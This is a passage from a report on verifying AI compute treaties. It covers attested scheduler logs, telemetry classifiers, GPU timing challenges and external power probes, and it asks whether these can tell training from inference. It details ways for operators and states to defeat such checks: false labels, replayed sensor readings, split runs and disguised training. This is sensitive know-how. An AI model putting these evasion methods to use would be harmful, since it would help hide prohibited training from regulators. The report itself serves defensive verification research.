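Baker and colleagues warn against relying on what enters and leaves a cluster, without examining the code, to tell training from inference. Inference should take in questions and put out answers, while training should take in a large data set and put out a set of weights. But the operator could encode the real model or data in inputs or outputs that look harmless. A cluster can also generate training data internally, so no data set has to enter it. An attested program could therefore correctly record every byte that crossed the boundary,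 and the inspector could still draw the wrong conclusion. Baker et al. conclude that the check has to cover what happens inside the cluster.

### Work that never passes through the scheduler

Slurm records the jobs that users submit to it. An administrator can also log in to a server and start a program directly. Slurm's central program then receives no message and writes no entry. The attestation still passes because the approved software correctly handled everything it received. The log is incomplete, even though every entry in it may be true.

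In the cluster of 1,000 GPUs, the log shows no idle chips, so the operator would need a false entry to hide unrecorded work, perhaps a job that reserves 256 GPUs and does nothing with them. Hiding work is easier in a cluster whose log shows a lot of idle time, because the work can run on chips that the log correctly lists as unassigned.

The "nojobs" setting would have the same effect for jobs that do go through Slurm. The inspector could guard against it by having the hardware measure the configuration file along with the program. But SchedMD notes that administrators can load a changed configuration into a running Slurm with a single command. A hash taken at server startup would then describe a file no longer in use. The approved program would have to measure the file again at every reload and log the new hash.

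A more thorough solution is to run approved software on the GPU servers themselves to record whatever the chips do, no matter who started the work. Baker and colleagues describe such schemes and point out that the software has to stay in place all the time. If the inspector checks only now and then, the operator could run other software between checks and still pass each one.

They list several ways to prevent or detect running a chip without approved software. The manufacturer could issue an update that makes it impossible to start the chip without that software, although manufacturers of other devices have tried this and left exploitable flaws. The chip could have a counter that advances with every clock cycle it spends without approved software. The inspector could send challenges at random times and require answers too quickly for the operator to swap the approved software back in. Each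 chip could also store the number of records it has produced, so the inspector would notice if the operator later withheld any.

### Readings from components that the operator controls

The energy field is meant to hold a measurement rather than a label, but Slurm does not take that measurement itself. According to SchedMD, it can read energy figures from sensors in the processor, from the management software of certain GPUs, or from the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's circuit board that administrators use to monitor and restart the machine. By default, Slurm collects no energy data.

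The operator owns all of these components. The attestation covers the server that writes the log, but the energy figure reaches that server as a message from elsewhere. If the controller sends a false number, the approved program signs it, and all the hashes match. The fire sensor that De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used was better protected because it was wired directly to the attested device. Slurm's figure may pass through the controller's software, a driver and a network before it reaches anything the inspector has attested.

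Users also have some influence, because SchedMD's Slurm scheduler lets them choose how often it samples a job's energy use for detailed profiles. Setting the interval to zero turns this sampling off.

The inspector could also demand attestation of the controller's software, which would leave only the sensor and the current. But interpreting the log also requires information that does not come from a sensor, such as the speed of the chips. Baker and colleagues consider a case where the inspector cannot trust the chips' designer, as might happen if a country designs its own. The designer could understate how fast the chips are. The log would then give the right number of GPU-hours, but the inspector would calculate too few operations from them. If the chips were twice as fast as stated, a training run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would look like 6 × 10^23. The draft treaty would allow a run of the smaller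 size with approval but ban one of the larger size.

A false chip speed in the specification does not affect the attestation, because nobody hashes the chip's performance. Baker et al. suggest comparing new chips with known ones to get an approximate figure. For a precise figure, the inspector could strip sample chips layer by layer, scan them with a microscope and work out how many operations the circuits can perform per clock cycle.

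### Machines that the log does not cover

An attestation report covers only the machine that signs it. A thousand valid reports show that a thousand machines run the approved software, but not whether the building contains other machines or what those are connected to. Slurm manages the servers listed in its configuration, and an administrator decides which servers to list.

A machine outside the log can work with machines inside it. Baker and colleagues describe a mixed cluster, in which some chips run the approved recording software and others do not. The unapproved chips can exchange data without recording it. An unapproved CPU, the general-purpose processor that directs the GPUs, could also send instructions to an approved GPU without recording them. The approved chips would pass every check because they run the software the inspector expects. A training run on 512 chips could appear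 in the log as one on 256, with half the computation.

For this reason, Baker et al. suggest making the chips check each other. Before joining a computation, a chip would request a certificate from the others, signed by the inspector, showing that they run the required software. Alternatively, the main CPU could keep a list of all the chips in its cluster in its records, so that the inspector would notice additions and omissions. The operator must also be unable to swap a chip after the check. Encrypted connections between the chips, repeated challenges, or security cameras that reveal tampering could prevent this.

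An inspector can also miss machines for more mundane reasons. SchedMD notes that the display command shows jobs from only one cluster by default, and that searching for jobs by server is unreliable if administrators added or removed servers while jobs were running. An operator with three clusters could mistakenly hand over a complete and accurate log of only one. The inspector needs a list of machines from another source to notice the omission.

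### Intact recorders with false inputs outside AI

Regulators in other fields have dealt with recorders that worked correctly on false inputs. European Union law requires most heavy trucks to carry a tachograph, a device that records driving and rest times so that the authorities can check whether drivers take their breaks. In the digital version, a motion sensor at the gearbox sends encrypted signals to a recording unit in the cab. Some drivers placed a magnet next to the sensor, which kept it from detecting movement. The tachograph then recorded a rest period while the truck was on the motorway. The encryption worked as designed, but the signal was already wrong when it left the sensor.

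In Regulation 1266/2009, the European Commission required new tachographs to compare the sensor's signal with motion data from at least one independent source, starting in October 2012. Better encryption would not have helped, but with this check a driver has to deceive two instruments consistently.

In 2016, local environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the air sampler of an air-quality monitoring station. The equipment analyzed the filtered air and automatically reported pollution readings that were too low. A court convicted the officials of damaging a computer information system, and in 2018 China's Supreme People's Court published the judgment as Guiding Case 104, for lower courts to consult in similar cases. Under that judgment, blocking the sampler counts as an attack on the computer system, even though the false data came in through the air intake.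 The court could punish the officials because it had authority over the people who ran the station, but an inspector checking another country's data centers would have no such authority over the people who fill in the labels.

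## Does it matter whether the customer, the operator or the state is lying?

So far this report has considered only lies by the operator. But many AI developers rent their chips from a cloud company, which has duties to a national regulator, and a government bound by an international agreement may also have something to hide. The same log can be strong evidence against one of these parties and weak evidence against another, because each controls different inputs to the log.

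| Who may be lying | Labels | Scheduler | Machines | Meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer, to an honest provider | Customer | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| The provider, to its regulator | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, except for the power company's meter |
| A state and its companies, to a foreign inspector | The state's side | The state's side | The state's side, perhaps including the chips' design | The state's side, unless the inspector installs others |

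### A customer lies to an honest provider

Suppose job 48213 belongs to an AI company that rents 256 GPUs from a cloud provider. The company tells the provider it is running a chatbot, but it is training a new model. The company chose the job's name and label, so those entries are only as reliable as the company. The provider's scheduler records the number of GPUs and the times, and the company can't edit them.

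*Governing Through the Cloud* sorts the data that providers hold by how easily a customer could falsify it. Customers can fake much of their identifying information, such as names, billing addresses and IP addresses. They would find it "highly difficult or impossible" to alter the record of which hardware they rented and for how many hours. Power use, network traffic and chip activity fall in between. A customer can change those readings only by changing the work itself, which would probably slow it down. Providers normally don't look at the customer's code or data.

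The paper appeared in 2024 and makes the case for using such records to govern AI. Cloud providers already keep them to send correct bills, maintain their machines and detect fraud. A regulator would not have to invent new technology or read anyone's code. The rules would affect few companies, because few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. Banks are the precedent, since the law already requires them to identify their customers and keep records of those customers' activity. The records could also help investigators find out who developed an AI system that later causes harm.

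Under the same proposal, providers would check some of what they record. A customer who wanted a large cluster would first declare what it was for. The provider's software would test this declaration against readings from the cluster, and staff would investigate the unclear cases. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier for such readings in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They note that a cloud tenant controls only its own programs, while someone who operates the hardware controls all the software on it.

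A dishonest customer can still divide the work. By the draft treaty's estimates, five jobs the size of number 48213 are enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. The customer could run them one after another at five providers, carrying the weights from each to the next. Every provider would keep a correct log of one medium-sized job. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares this with "structuring", in which criminals split a payment into small amounts to stay below a bank's reporting threshold. Providers could detect it by sharing information. They could also monitor how fast a customer uses computation, since one part of a large run may use it as fast as the whole run would.

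Attestation does little for the provider here, because the provider knows what software it runs on its own servers. Attestation is more useful to the regulator, especially if the provider may be lying.

### The provider lies to its regulator

When a customer rents chips at arm's length, the two sides keep each other fairly honest about the hours, because the customer will not pay for hours it didn't get and the provider does not want to give any away. But *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that some cloud companies, such as Google, train models themselves, and that others have close financial ties to an AI developer, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and Amazon does with Anthropic. It warns that both sides in such arrangements profit from fast progress and have unusually strong incentives "to collude on false reporting".

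Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a way to use providers' logs that governments could introduce within about a year. They write for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces American export controls. The United States might one day let foreign cloud companies buy its chips only if they limit how much computation they sell to certain customers. BIS would then need to know how much each customer received. Under what Avellar and Grunewald call compute provisioning audits, the answer would come from cluster allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics, in four steps:

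1. The provider collects the logs and billing records for each customer, with readings such as utilization or power draw where it has them.
2. The provider calculates how many FLOP each customer used.
3. The provider adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, the provider sends the results to BIS or an accredited auditor, with supporting records.

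The provider performs all four steps, and the supporting records that BIS or the auditor sees also come from the provider. The comparison in step 3 would catch a clerical error, or a fraud by someone who could change only one set of records, but it would not catch a provider that falsified the log and the bills together.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as "novel", meaning that nobody yet uses them for export controls or in other verification systems, and as "relatively invasive". They rate the audits' effectiveness as "medium", meaning that they provide meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around them. These ratings are their own judgment and are not based on tests. They concede that most of their proposals rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or chip owner, whose documents could be false.

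They argue that a check can be useful even if companies can evade it. A company that wants to cheat has to set up front companies, spread its work over several providers or forge papers, which costs money and creates chances for mistakes. If BIS combines several imperfect checks, the expense and the risk of mistakes add up. BIS also has few staff for the number of chips it oversees, so a check that takes little staff time and catches careless violators may do more good than a thorough one that BIS can rarely carry out.

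This is a good argument against a customer, who has to pay for every evasion. It is weaker against a provider that only has to change a number in its own report. The provider still risks being caught, because a national regulator can get invoices from customers, sales records from chip sellers and meter readings from the power company. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends spot checks, a register of chip sales and a scheme to encourage whistleblowers.

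Some companies may go to great lengths to mislead a regulator. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the men showed inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, of servers that had already left the country. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

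An attested log would improve the provisioning audits in one respect, because a provider could no longer wait until the half-yearly report was due and then delete a job it wanted to hide. The provider would have to plan the deception before the job started, for instance by registering a forbidden customer under another name.

### How many FLOP, and who supplies the numbers?

For step 2, Avellar and Grunewald give a formula and refer to the method of compute accounting in *Governing Through the Cloud*:

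FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators.

An accelerator is a chip such as a GPU. Utilization is the share of its peak speed that the chip actually reaches, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. In the cluster of 1,000 GPUs, suppose that each can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and reaches 40 percent of that. Thirty days have 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is

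10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. (The draft treaty's figures for the H100 imply roughly two and a half times as much per hour, because they assume faster training.) If the whole cluster had worked on one training run, that run would be just over the treaty's limit of 10^24.

If the provider reports a utilization of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the calculated total falls to a quarter, about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and a prohibited run is classed as one that only needs approval. The scheduler log lists the same jobs on the same GPUs for the same hours in both cases.

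The utilization figure usually comes from counters on the chips, which the provider's software reads and passes on. An honest provider can use these counters to check a customer, but a regulator who suspects the provider has to rely on readings that the provider reports. Attesting the log does not prove that those readings are accurate, and the same is true of Slurm's energy readings.

The regulator could avoid the question by choosing the utilization itself. Where no measurement exists, Avellar and Grunewald suggest multiplying the billed hours by a default value. To guard against any false report, the regulator would have to assume a utilization of 1, which gives a ceiling of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the month. The calculation then needs only the peak speed, the number of chips and the hours, and an attested scheduler records the last two itself. But an honest provider whose chips ran at 10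 percent utilization would appear to have supplied ten times as much computation as it did.

Even the peak speed depends on which number format the operator uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the published peaks of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, which are less precise. An operator who declared the slower format and used the faster one would halve the calculated total.

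The formula has no term for the workload type. If the rule limits how much computation a customer may buy for any purpose, a false "inference" label makes no difference, and to evade it the provider would have to lie about the amount or about who the customer was. Enforcing a rule that limits only training requires the label as well as the total.

### A state and its companies lie to a foreign inspector

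Avellar and Grunewald suggest that their methods could also help to monitor international agreements on AI. Most of these methods require some trust in the chip owner, but under such an agreement the owner may belong to the side being inspected. Baker and colleagues plan for this situation, in which a government may have to prove its own compliance, and look for methods that work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance".

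Much of a national regulator's confidence comes from asking people with different interests. If a state organizes the violation, the customer, the provider and the regulator can all be following the same instructions. The invoices then match the log because somebody made them match, and the power company's readings may match too. A second document normally makes a claim more believable, but it adds little when one party could have prepared both. The argument that the burdens of evasion add up is also weaker, although the state would still have to keep its false records consistent.

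A state can get a company's help without owning it. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and companies to assist the country's intelligence services if directed, and that in 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. The paper cites these cases to explain why foreign customers might distrust a cloud provider. An inspector has the same reason to doubt that a provider is independent of its government.

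If the chip supplier is also on the state's side, the inspector can no longer safely assume that the security hardware holds. A dishonest manufacturer could vouch for a key that the operator keeps on an ordinary laptop, and the operator could then sign any log it liked. The supplier usually also decides which system software a chip will accept. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to revoke an untrusted supplier's cryptographic key and give this power to the inspector, but they still count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any scheme that relies on features built into the chips.

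Even if both sides trust the hardware, the inspector needs to know where the readings come from. Kimpson and colleagues object that utilization counters, on-chip clocks and measurements of memory traffic all "read silicon the operator controls". To rely on them, an inspector would need attested monitoring software on the chip and a tamper-resistant path for the readings, which Kimpson and colleagues conclude "do not yet exist". They study power meters outside the chips as an alternative, but find that power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly.

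An inspector who discovers a violation, perhaps from intelligence, must also work out who is responsible. A customer may have deceived its provider, or a company its government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and host governments to report violations, because they should usually notice one before a foreign inspector does. If a government reports a company, the company is probably to blame, but a government's silence is some evidence that it was involved. An attested log could help by showing what the provider had on record at the time. If the log showed 256 GPUs under a banned company's name for ten days, the provider could hardly claim not to have known about the customer.

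The people who run the data center are harder to control than its records. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programs and staff interviews as verification methods. They say the success of these methods depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A log that might be false can still give interviewers specific claims to ask about. If job 48213 really served a chatbot for ten days in November, several members of the serving team should be able to describe the job in separate interviews, including what went wrong and who fixed it.

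## Can the attested software check the declaration itself?

So far the attested program has only copied the label it received. If it also ran on the GPU servers, it could examine job 48213 during those ten days and record whether the work looked like inference. To get a false entry into the log, the operator would then have to make the work look like something else to the program, which should be harder than typing a false label.

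### Certificates for workloads

Baker and colleagues develop this idea as "hardware-backed workload certificates". A certificate is a signed statement of how a chip's results came about, for example that a particular program and data set produced a particular model. A limited version already exists as open-source software. The full design depends on secure boot, a hardware feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. Both the AI chips and the CPUs that direct them would need it, and the operator must not be able to disable it without leaving evidence.

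The approved system software would handle every job in four steps:

1. The operator declares, in a fixed format, whether the job is training or inference and where the weights, the training data and the users' data will be.
2. The software compares this declaration with the job's code and with the data that moves through the chips.
3. The software checks that the model, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test.
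4. The software signs a certificate and keeps enough information for an inspector to notice if the operator later withholds it.

An ordinary scheduler log has no equivalent of the second step. Suppose the operator declares job 48213 as inference and gives the memory addresses of the chatbot's weights. Inference leaves weights unchanged, so the software can watch those addresses for changes. In training, the chips repeatedly combine their weight updates in an operation called all-reduce, and the cluster's main output at the end is a set of weights. Chips that share an inference job may also use all-reduce, but on intermediate results, so the software has to know which data are the weights. The code offers more clues, since a training program has to calculate the error and adjust the weights.

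The software could run these tests itself, or the inspector could run secret tests in a trusted execution environment that reveals only whether the job passed. The software could also sign a record of the data for the inspector to test later on a separate cluster that both sides trust.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reveal missing certificates besides storing a count. A chip can keep the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The inspector gives the chip a password at start-up, and if the chip can still return it months later, the memory never lost power. Each certificate can state how many GPU-hours it covers, so that the total comes up short if the operator leaves one out. Under offline licensing, the chip sends out its certificates at intervals and limits its own functions if no confirmation arrives in time.

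### Why the comparison is unsolved

According to Baker and colleagues, comparing a job with its declaration is an open research problem, even if the inspector can trust the system software and that software can read all of the chip's memory. The operator writes the code and chooses the data, and may have designed both to pass the tests. For example, a program can be structured like training but only load results that another computer calculated earlier and the operator hid in the data.

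To check the declared code, the inspector's software could test whether it has the expected structure, or another AI model could read it and look for anything suspicious. Mathematical proofs about the code would be stronger, but developers might have to write their programs in a restrictive format, which would slow them down. For the data, the software could compare statistics such as word frequencies with those of normal training data, or trace a sample back to a public source. But what counts as normal is changing, because developers increasingly train on AI-generated data.

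Baker and colleagues note that the software can store the programs securely, so the inspector can test them again once better methods exist. An operator who plans to cheat for years could therefore be caught later by methods that don't exist yet.

The attested software would also have to be much larger. A program that copies labels is short enough for an inspector to read closely, but one that examines memory and code has to be part of the system software. Linux has millions of lines of code, and in recent years researchers have found over 1,000 security vulnerabilities in it. Baker and colleagues think that a special-purpose system could be far smaller, and point to existing hypervisors (programs that keep virtual machines apart) with only tens of thousands of lines. Even so, the inspector could be less sure of the program *P* in the formula *r* = *P*(*x*), despite knowing more about its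 input *x*.

### Nine readings per second

Rahman and Tajdari avoid the problem of understanding the operator's code by not looking at it. Their program uses nine readings that Nvidia's standard management library provides for every recent Nvidia GPU:

- how busy the processor is, and how busy the memory is;
- how much memory is in use;
- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
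- the data traffic into and out of the GPU.

Taking these readings once a second does not measurably slow the GPU, and they do not include weights, training data or code.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200, a recent data center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that they disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were other workloads, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each. They used these statistics to build a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a window shows training.

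A simpler rule based only on how much arithmetic the chip does for each byte it fetches from memory would not have been enough. That ratio tends to be high in training, but 101 of the 286 non-training configurations that Rahman and Tajdari measured fell within training's range. The forest therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of the windows correctly. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training windows and mistook 3.1 percent of the others for training. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the data and tested on that model, accuracy on undisguised work was still above 99 percent, so an inspector could probably use the classifier on a new Nvidia chip.

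If all 684,000 GPU-hours of declared inference in the example cluster were genuine, a classifier with a 3.1 percent error rate would flag about 21,000 of them as training. A prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 280,000 GPU-hours, so that many false alarms would not look like a prohibited run. But the errors may not be spread evenly. If the classifier consistently misjudges one kind of inference, it could flag an entire correctly declared job as training.

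### Training in disguise

Rahman and Tajdari spent most of their effort trying to fool the classifier. Over five rounds, they devised new disguises, 20 families in all, and retrained the classifier on them. Some disguises change how busy the GPU is or how much memory it uses, some imitate other kinds of work, and some mix training with inference or spread training over several GPUs. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on.

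A real operator might use a disguise that the inspector has never encountered. Rahman and Tajdari estimated how well the classifier would do in that case by removing one family at a time from the training data and testing on the missing family.

| Disguises left out of the training data | Detection |
|---|---|
| Average of the 18 families designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% |
| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
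| The four families that use several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| The two families designed with access to the classifier | 43% and 87% |

The averages give every family equal weight, but an operator would choose the one that works best, so they are less reassuring than they look. Even among the 18 families designed without access to the classifier, one had a detection rate of only 59 percent. But that family used a single GPU, and nobody trains a leading model on just one. When several GPUs train a model together, the traffic between them shows in each GPU's readings.

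For the two hardest families, the evader could study the classifier from the previous round. Some of these disguises initially escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. The figures of 43 and 87 percent come from a classifier later trained on similar attacks. The 43 percent figure is for a method that adjusts only a small part of a model and hides this training among a lot of inference. Such training uses little computation, so it matters less under a treaty that sets thresholds for large runs than under one that also covers later adaptation.

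Rahman and Tajdari describe an evader gaining access to the classifier as a disaster scenario for governance, comparable to a developer stealing it from the regulator. With an attested log, the operator might routinely have this access, because it has to approve the classifier program before running it on its own servers and would normally read it first. The inspector could keep the classifier secret by running it in a trusted execution environment, as Baker and colleagues suggest for other tests, but the operator would then have to accept a program that it cannot fully examine.

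The experiments also leave out large clusters, which matter most. Every run used a single server with at most eight GPUs, whereas job 48213 uses 256. The disguises used a common AI programming library, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test what an operator could do by rewriting the low-level code that runs on the GPU. They also name inference for many simultaneous users as a gap in their data, which is the work a chatbot like "chat-serve-eu" does.

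Rahman and Tajdari have a physical argument for expecting the method to keep working. Calculating the weight changes takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward, so training on a text takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. An evader can spread this energy use over a longer time or train less, but can't avoid it. However, the monitor has no record of how much text a job has processed, so it can't check the ratio directly. The argument mainly shows that disguising training makes it take longer. Rahman and Tajdari think the delay would be prohibitive for a leading model, but they have not measured it at that scale.

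### Two assumptions about the operator

All of these figures depend on the readings being genuine. They normally are when a cloud customer tries to hide training from an honest provider, but an operator controls the software that passes the readings on. Against an operator, Rahman and Tajdari therefore make two assumptions:

- the operator cannot switch off the readings or alter them;
- the operator cannot send invented readings to the monitor.

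They state that software alone cannot guarantee either of these, and that the chips would need additional hardware protection. None of their 421 disguised runs involved a false reading, so the 98.2 percent figure does not apply to an operator who can produce one.

For job 48213, the monitor would receive nine readings a second from each of 256 GPUs for ten days, or about 2 billion numbers. If the operator controls the software that delivers them, it can record the readings of a real chatbot once and replay them while the GPUs do something else, which is probably easier than inventing that many numbers without a mistake.

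### Testing a GPU that nobody trusts

An inspector who can't rely on the readings could give the GPU an unpredictable problem and time the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for the case where the inspector trusts neither the server nor the GPU. The operator's software can report a false temperature, but it can't make up the correct answer to the problem, and it can't return that answer quickly unless suitable hardware is free to work on it.

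They test four kinds of task. The first is a search for an input whose hash falls below a target value, which takes many attempts in parallel. The second is a long calculation in which each step needs the previous step's result. The third multiplies large tables of numbers on the same circuits that AI models use. In the fourth, the inspector fills much of the GPU's memory with random data, then at random moments asks for a hash that the GPU can compute quickly only if the data are still there.

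Monfared and colleagues ran these tests on two Nvidia GPUs, the older T4 and the H100. The calculations took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of random data, an H100 took over 350 milliseconds longer to respond if the data had moved to the server's main memory. A language model with 72 billion parameters needed so much space that it pushed part of the data out, causing a detectable delay.

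A quick, correct answer is good evidence that some GPU had free capacity at that moment. A slow answer is weak evidence of anything, because the operator can wait before replying. The method can therefore support a log entry that lists a chip as idle, but not one that says a busy chip was doing inference. Checking idle entries is still useful, because chips listed as idle are a convenient place for unrecorded work. Monfared and colleagues tested only inference as the competing work, so their results don't show whether training would cause a different delay.

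The inspector also needs to know which GPU produced the response. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences, but it identifies only the GPU's model, so another GPU of the same model could be substituted. With 1,000 identical GPUs, the inspector would have to test them all at once and be sure there were no spares.

The tests also take up GPU resources. The three calculation tasks have to run continuously, so they use power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test hardly affects speed, but it occupies most of an H100's memory for as long as the inspector wants to be able to run it. Monfared and colleagues describe their signals as heuristic. They set no thresholds, report no rates of false alarms or missed cases, and do not claim to prove that a GPU ran any particular program correctly.

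### Where the checker sits

A program can only check information that reaches it, so its position in the cluster limits which claims its records can support. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares several positions for monitoring how a cluster's chips are connected. The table adds the scheduler and positions from other proposals.

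| Position | Information available there | Information missing there |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Requests, reserved chips, times | What the chips do |
| Cluster management software | The layout of the whole cluster | Machines or changes that administrators hide from it |
| Server CPU | The server's own connections and the code it sends to its GPUs | The layout of the rest of the cluster |
| Network card or switch | Traffic of the devices directly connected to it | Work inside each server, and the content of encrypted traffic |
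| AI chip | Its own code, memory and activity | What other chips contribute to the job |
| Processor in front of the AI chip | Everything that enters or leaves the chip, and part of its internal state | Chips that lack such a processor |

Management software has access to the most complete information, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could secure it without leaving easy ways around the protections. Firmware on a single chip or switch may be easier to protect, but has access only to local information. They suggest meters on each AI chip that count clock cycles or another sign of activity, with a key inside the chip to sign the counts. The inspector would receive the matching public key before the measurements began.

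Signed counts do not show whether the operator left out some chips. O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypting all traffic that leaves an AI chip and giving the decryption keys only to approved chips, so that an unapproved chip could not join the work. The list of approved chips would need frequent updates, because chips in large clusters fail regularly. An operator might also split a training run between two officially separate clusters. A few compromised devices could be enough to carry the weight updates between them.

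The last row of the table describes the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure together with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt and sign them. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign anything.

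A guarantee processor can attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result. Suppose three devices perform *X*, *Y* and *Z* operations on the way to a result *K*. Another guarantee processor can combine their receipts into the statement that *K* took *X* + *Y* + *Z* operations. It can then reduce this to the less revealing statement that *K* took fewer than a limit *L*. For a trained model, the receipts go back to the random numbers from which training began.

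This would help against a customer who splits a training run among five providers. If all five had flexHEG devices, the weights would arrive at the next provider with a record of the computation already used to train them. The inspector would need a rule for weights that arrive without a record. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge, as an open problem, that an operator might disguise the results of uncounted computation as training data and bring them in.

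In the original concept, the devices would enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves, and no authority would need to know where they were. Petrie and colleagues now consider this unlikely to be feasible, at least at first. Malicious intent isn't a technical property that a chip could detect, and many safety requirements are too imprecise to check automatically. Petrie and colleagues expect that people will need to see some of the information and that early versions will also need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of the devices and their owners. They call their descriptions of the individual mechanisms "rough sketches".

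### The same problem one layer down

Suppose that the attested logger includes the classifier by Rahman and Tajdari and no longer accepts labels from anyone. Let *y* be the readings, *Q* the classifier and *P* the program that writes the log. The record for job 48213 is then

*r* = *P*(*Q*(*y*)),

and it lists the job as inference because the classifier concluded that from the readings. At least three situations could lie behind this entry:

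- The GPUs run a chatbot.
- The GPUs train a model, and the operator has disguised the work well enough to deceive the classifier.
- The GPUs train a model without any disguise, and the operator's software sends the classifier readings from a real chatbot.

The hashes and signatures are valid in all three situations, so the record still does not strictly prove that the job was inference. If the readings are genuine, only the first two situations are possible, so the inspector is better off than with a typed label. The detection rates give some idea of how often a disguise succeeds, and the disguise uses some of the operator's computing time. If the operator can replace the readings, a false entry again takes almost no effort, and the inspector has to trust the path between the sensors and the classifier instead of a label.

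To protect that path, Rahman and Tajdari call for three additions to the hardware and its firmware. The monitor must read the values from a source that the operator's software cannot change. The readings must carry a signature from a key in the hardware and a nonce, so that the operator cannot reuse old readings. Secure boot must cover the monitoring program and the classifier, because the operator could otherwise install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

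Attesting the logging program would meet only the third requirement. A nonce that the program adds at the end does not meet the second, because the readings may already be old by then. The readings have to be signed before they reach any software that the operator can change.

Current GPUs do not provide such a path. According to Monfared and colleagues, even the H100 has no built-in protected log of its own use, and an operator with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. The H100's confidential-computing mode could be a starting point, since it gives the GPU its own attestation key and measures its firmware (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). But Monfared and colleagues say that this mode gives the readings only basic protection and does not guarantee that they correctly show how much the chip has computed.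 An inspector can therefore receive false readings from a GPU even if the security hardware is completely trustworthy.

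## Can instruments outside the operator's control check the log?

An inspector who can't trust the GPU's own readings can install a separate instrument, such as a current probe clamped around the GPU's power cable. The probe measures the magnetic field around the cable and sends its readings straight to the inspector. The readings never pass through a chip or program that the operator controls, so the operator cannot forge them in software or replay old ones.

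To fake such a reading, the operator has to change the current itself, which depends on what the GPU is doing. If job 48213 had left its 256 GPUs idle, the meter would show far less power than a chatbot or a training run uses.

Baker and colleagues count such instruments among their six layers of verification. They distinguish analog sensors, such as power meters, from network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange. Inspectors could add either kind to existing data centers without replacing the AI chips. But somebody has to design the instruments, install them and protect them from tampering. Inspectors also have to infer the workload type from the readings, and Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems in interpreting the data.

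### What type of work ran?

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested how well current alone can answer this question. They clamped a probe around the auxiliary power cable of one Nvidia H200, a data center GPU, and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 680 covered inference and three forms of training for each of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 covered 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle GPU.

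Gargiulo and Kulp found that training is easiest to recognize by the optimizer update, the phase of each training step that changes the weights. Memory speed probably limits this phase, so the current drops briefly and fluctuates in a distinctive way.

Like Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp used random forests. One forest decides whether a recording shows AI work at all, and a second separates training from inference. The forests use 30 statistics, mostly about how much of the fluctuation in the current is fast and how much is slow. When tested on models it had not been trained on, the classifier labeled 97 percent of the recordings correctly, while calling everything "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. The classifier still reached about 95 percent with one reading in every 256, so the probe does not have to be this fast.

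Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to make training look like inference. They made another 680 recordings with four disguises:

- splitting each optimizer update into small pieces, with inference in between;
- throttling the training;
- mixing real training steps with decoy inference;
- mixing decoy inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that changes only a small set of weights.

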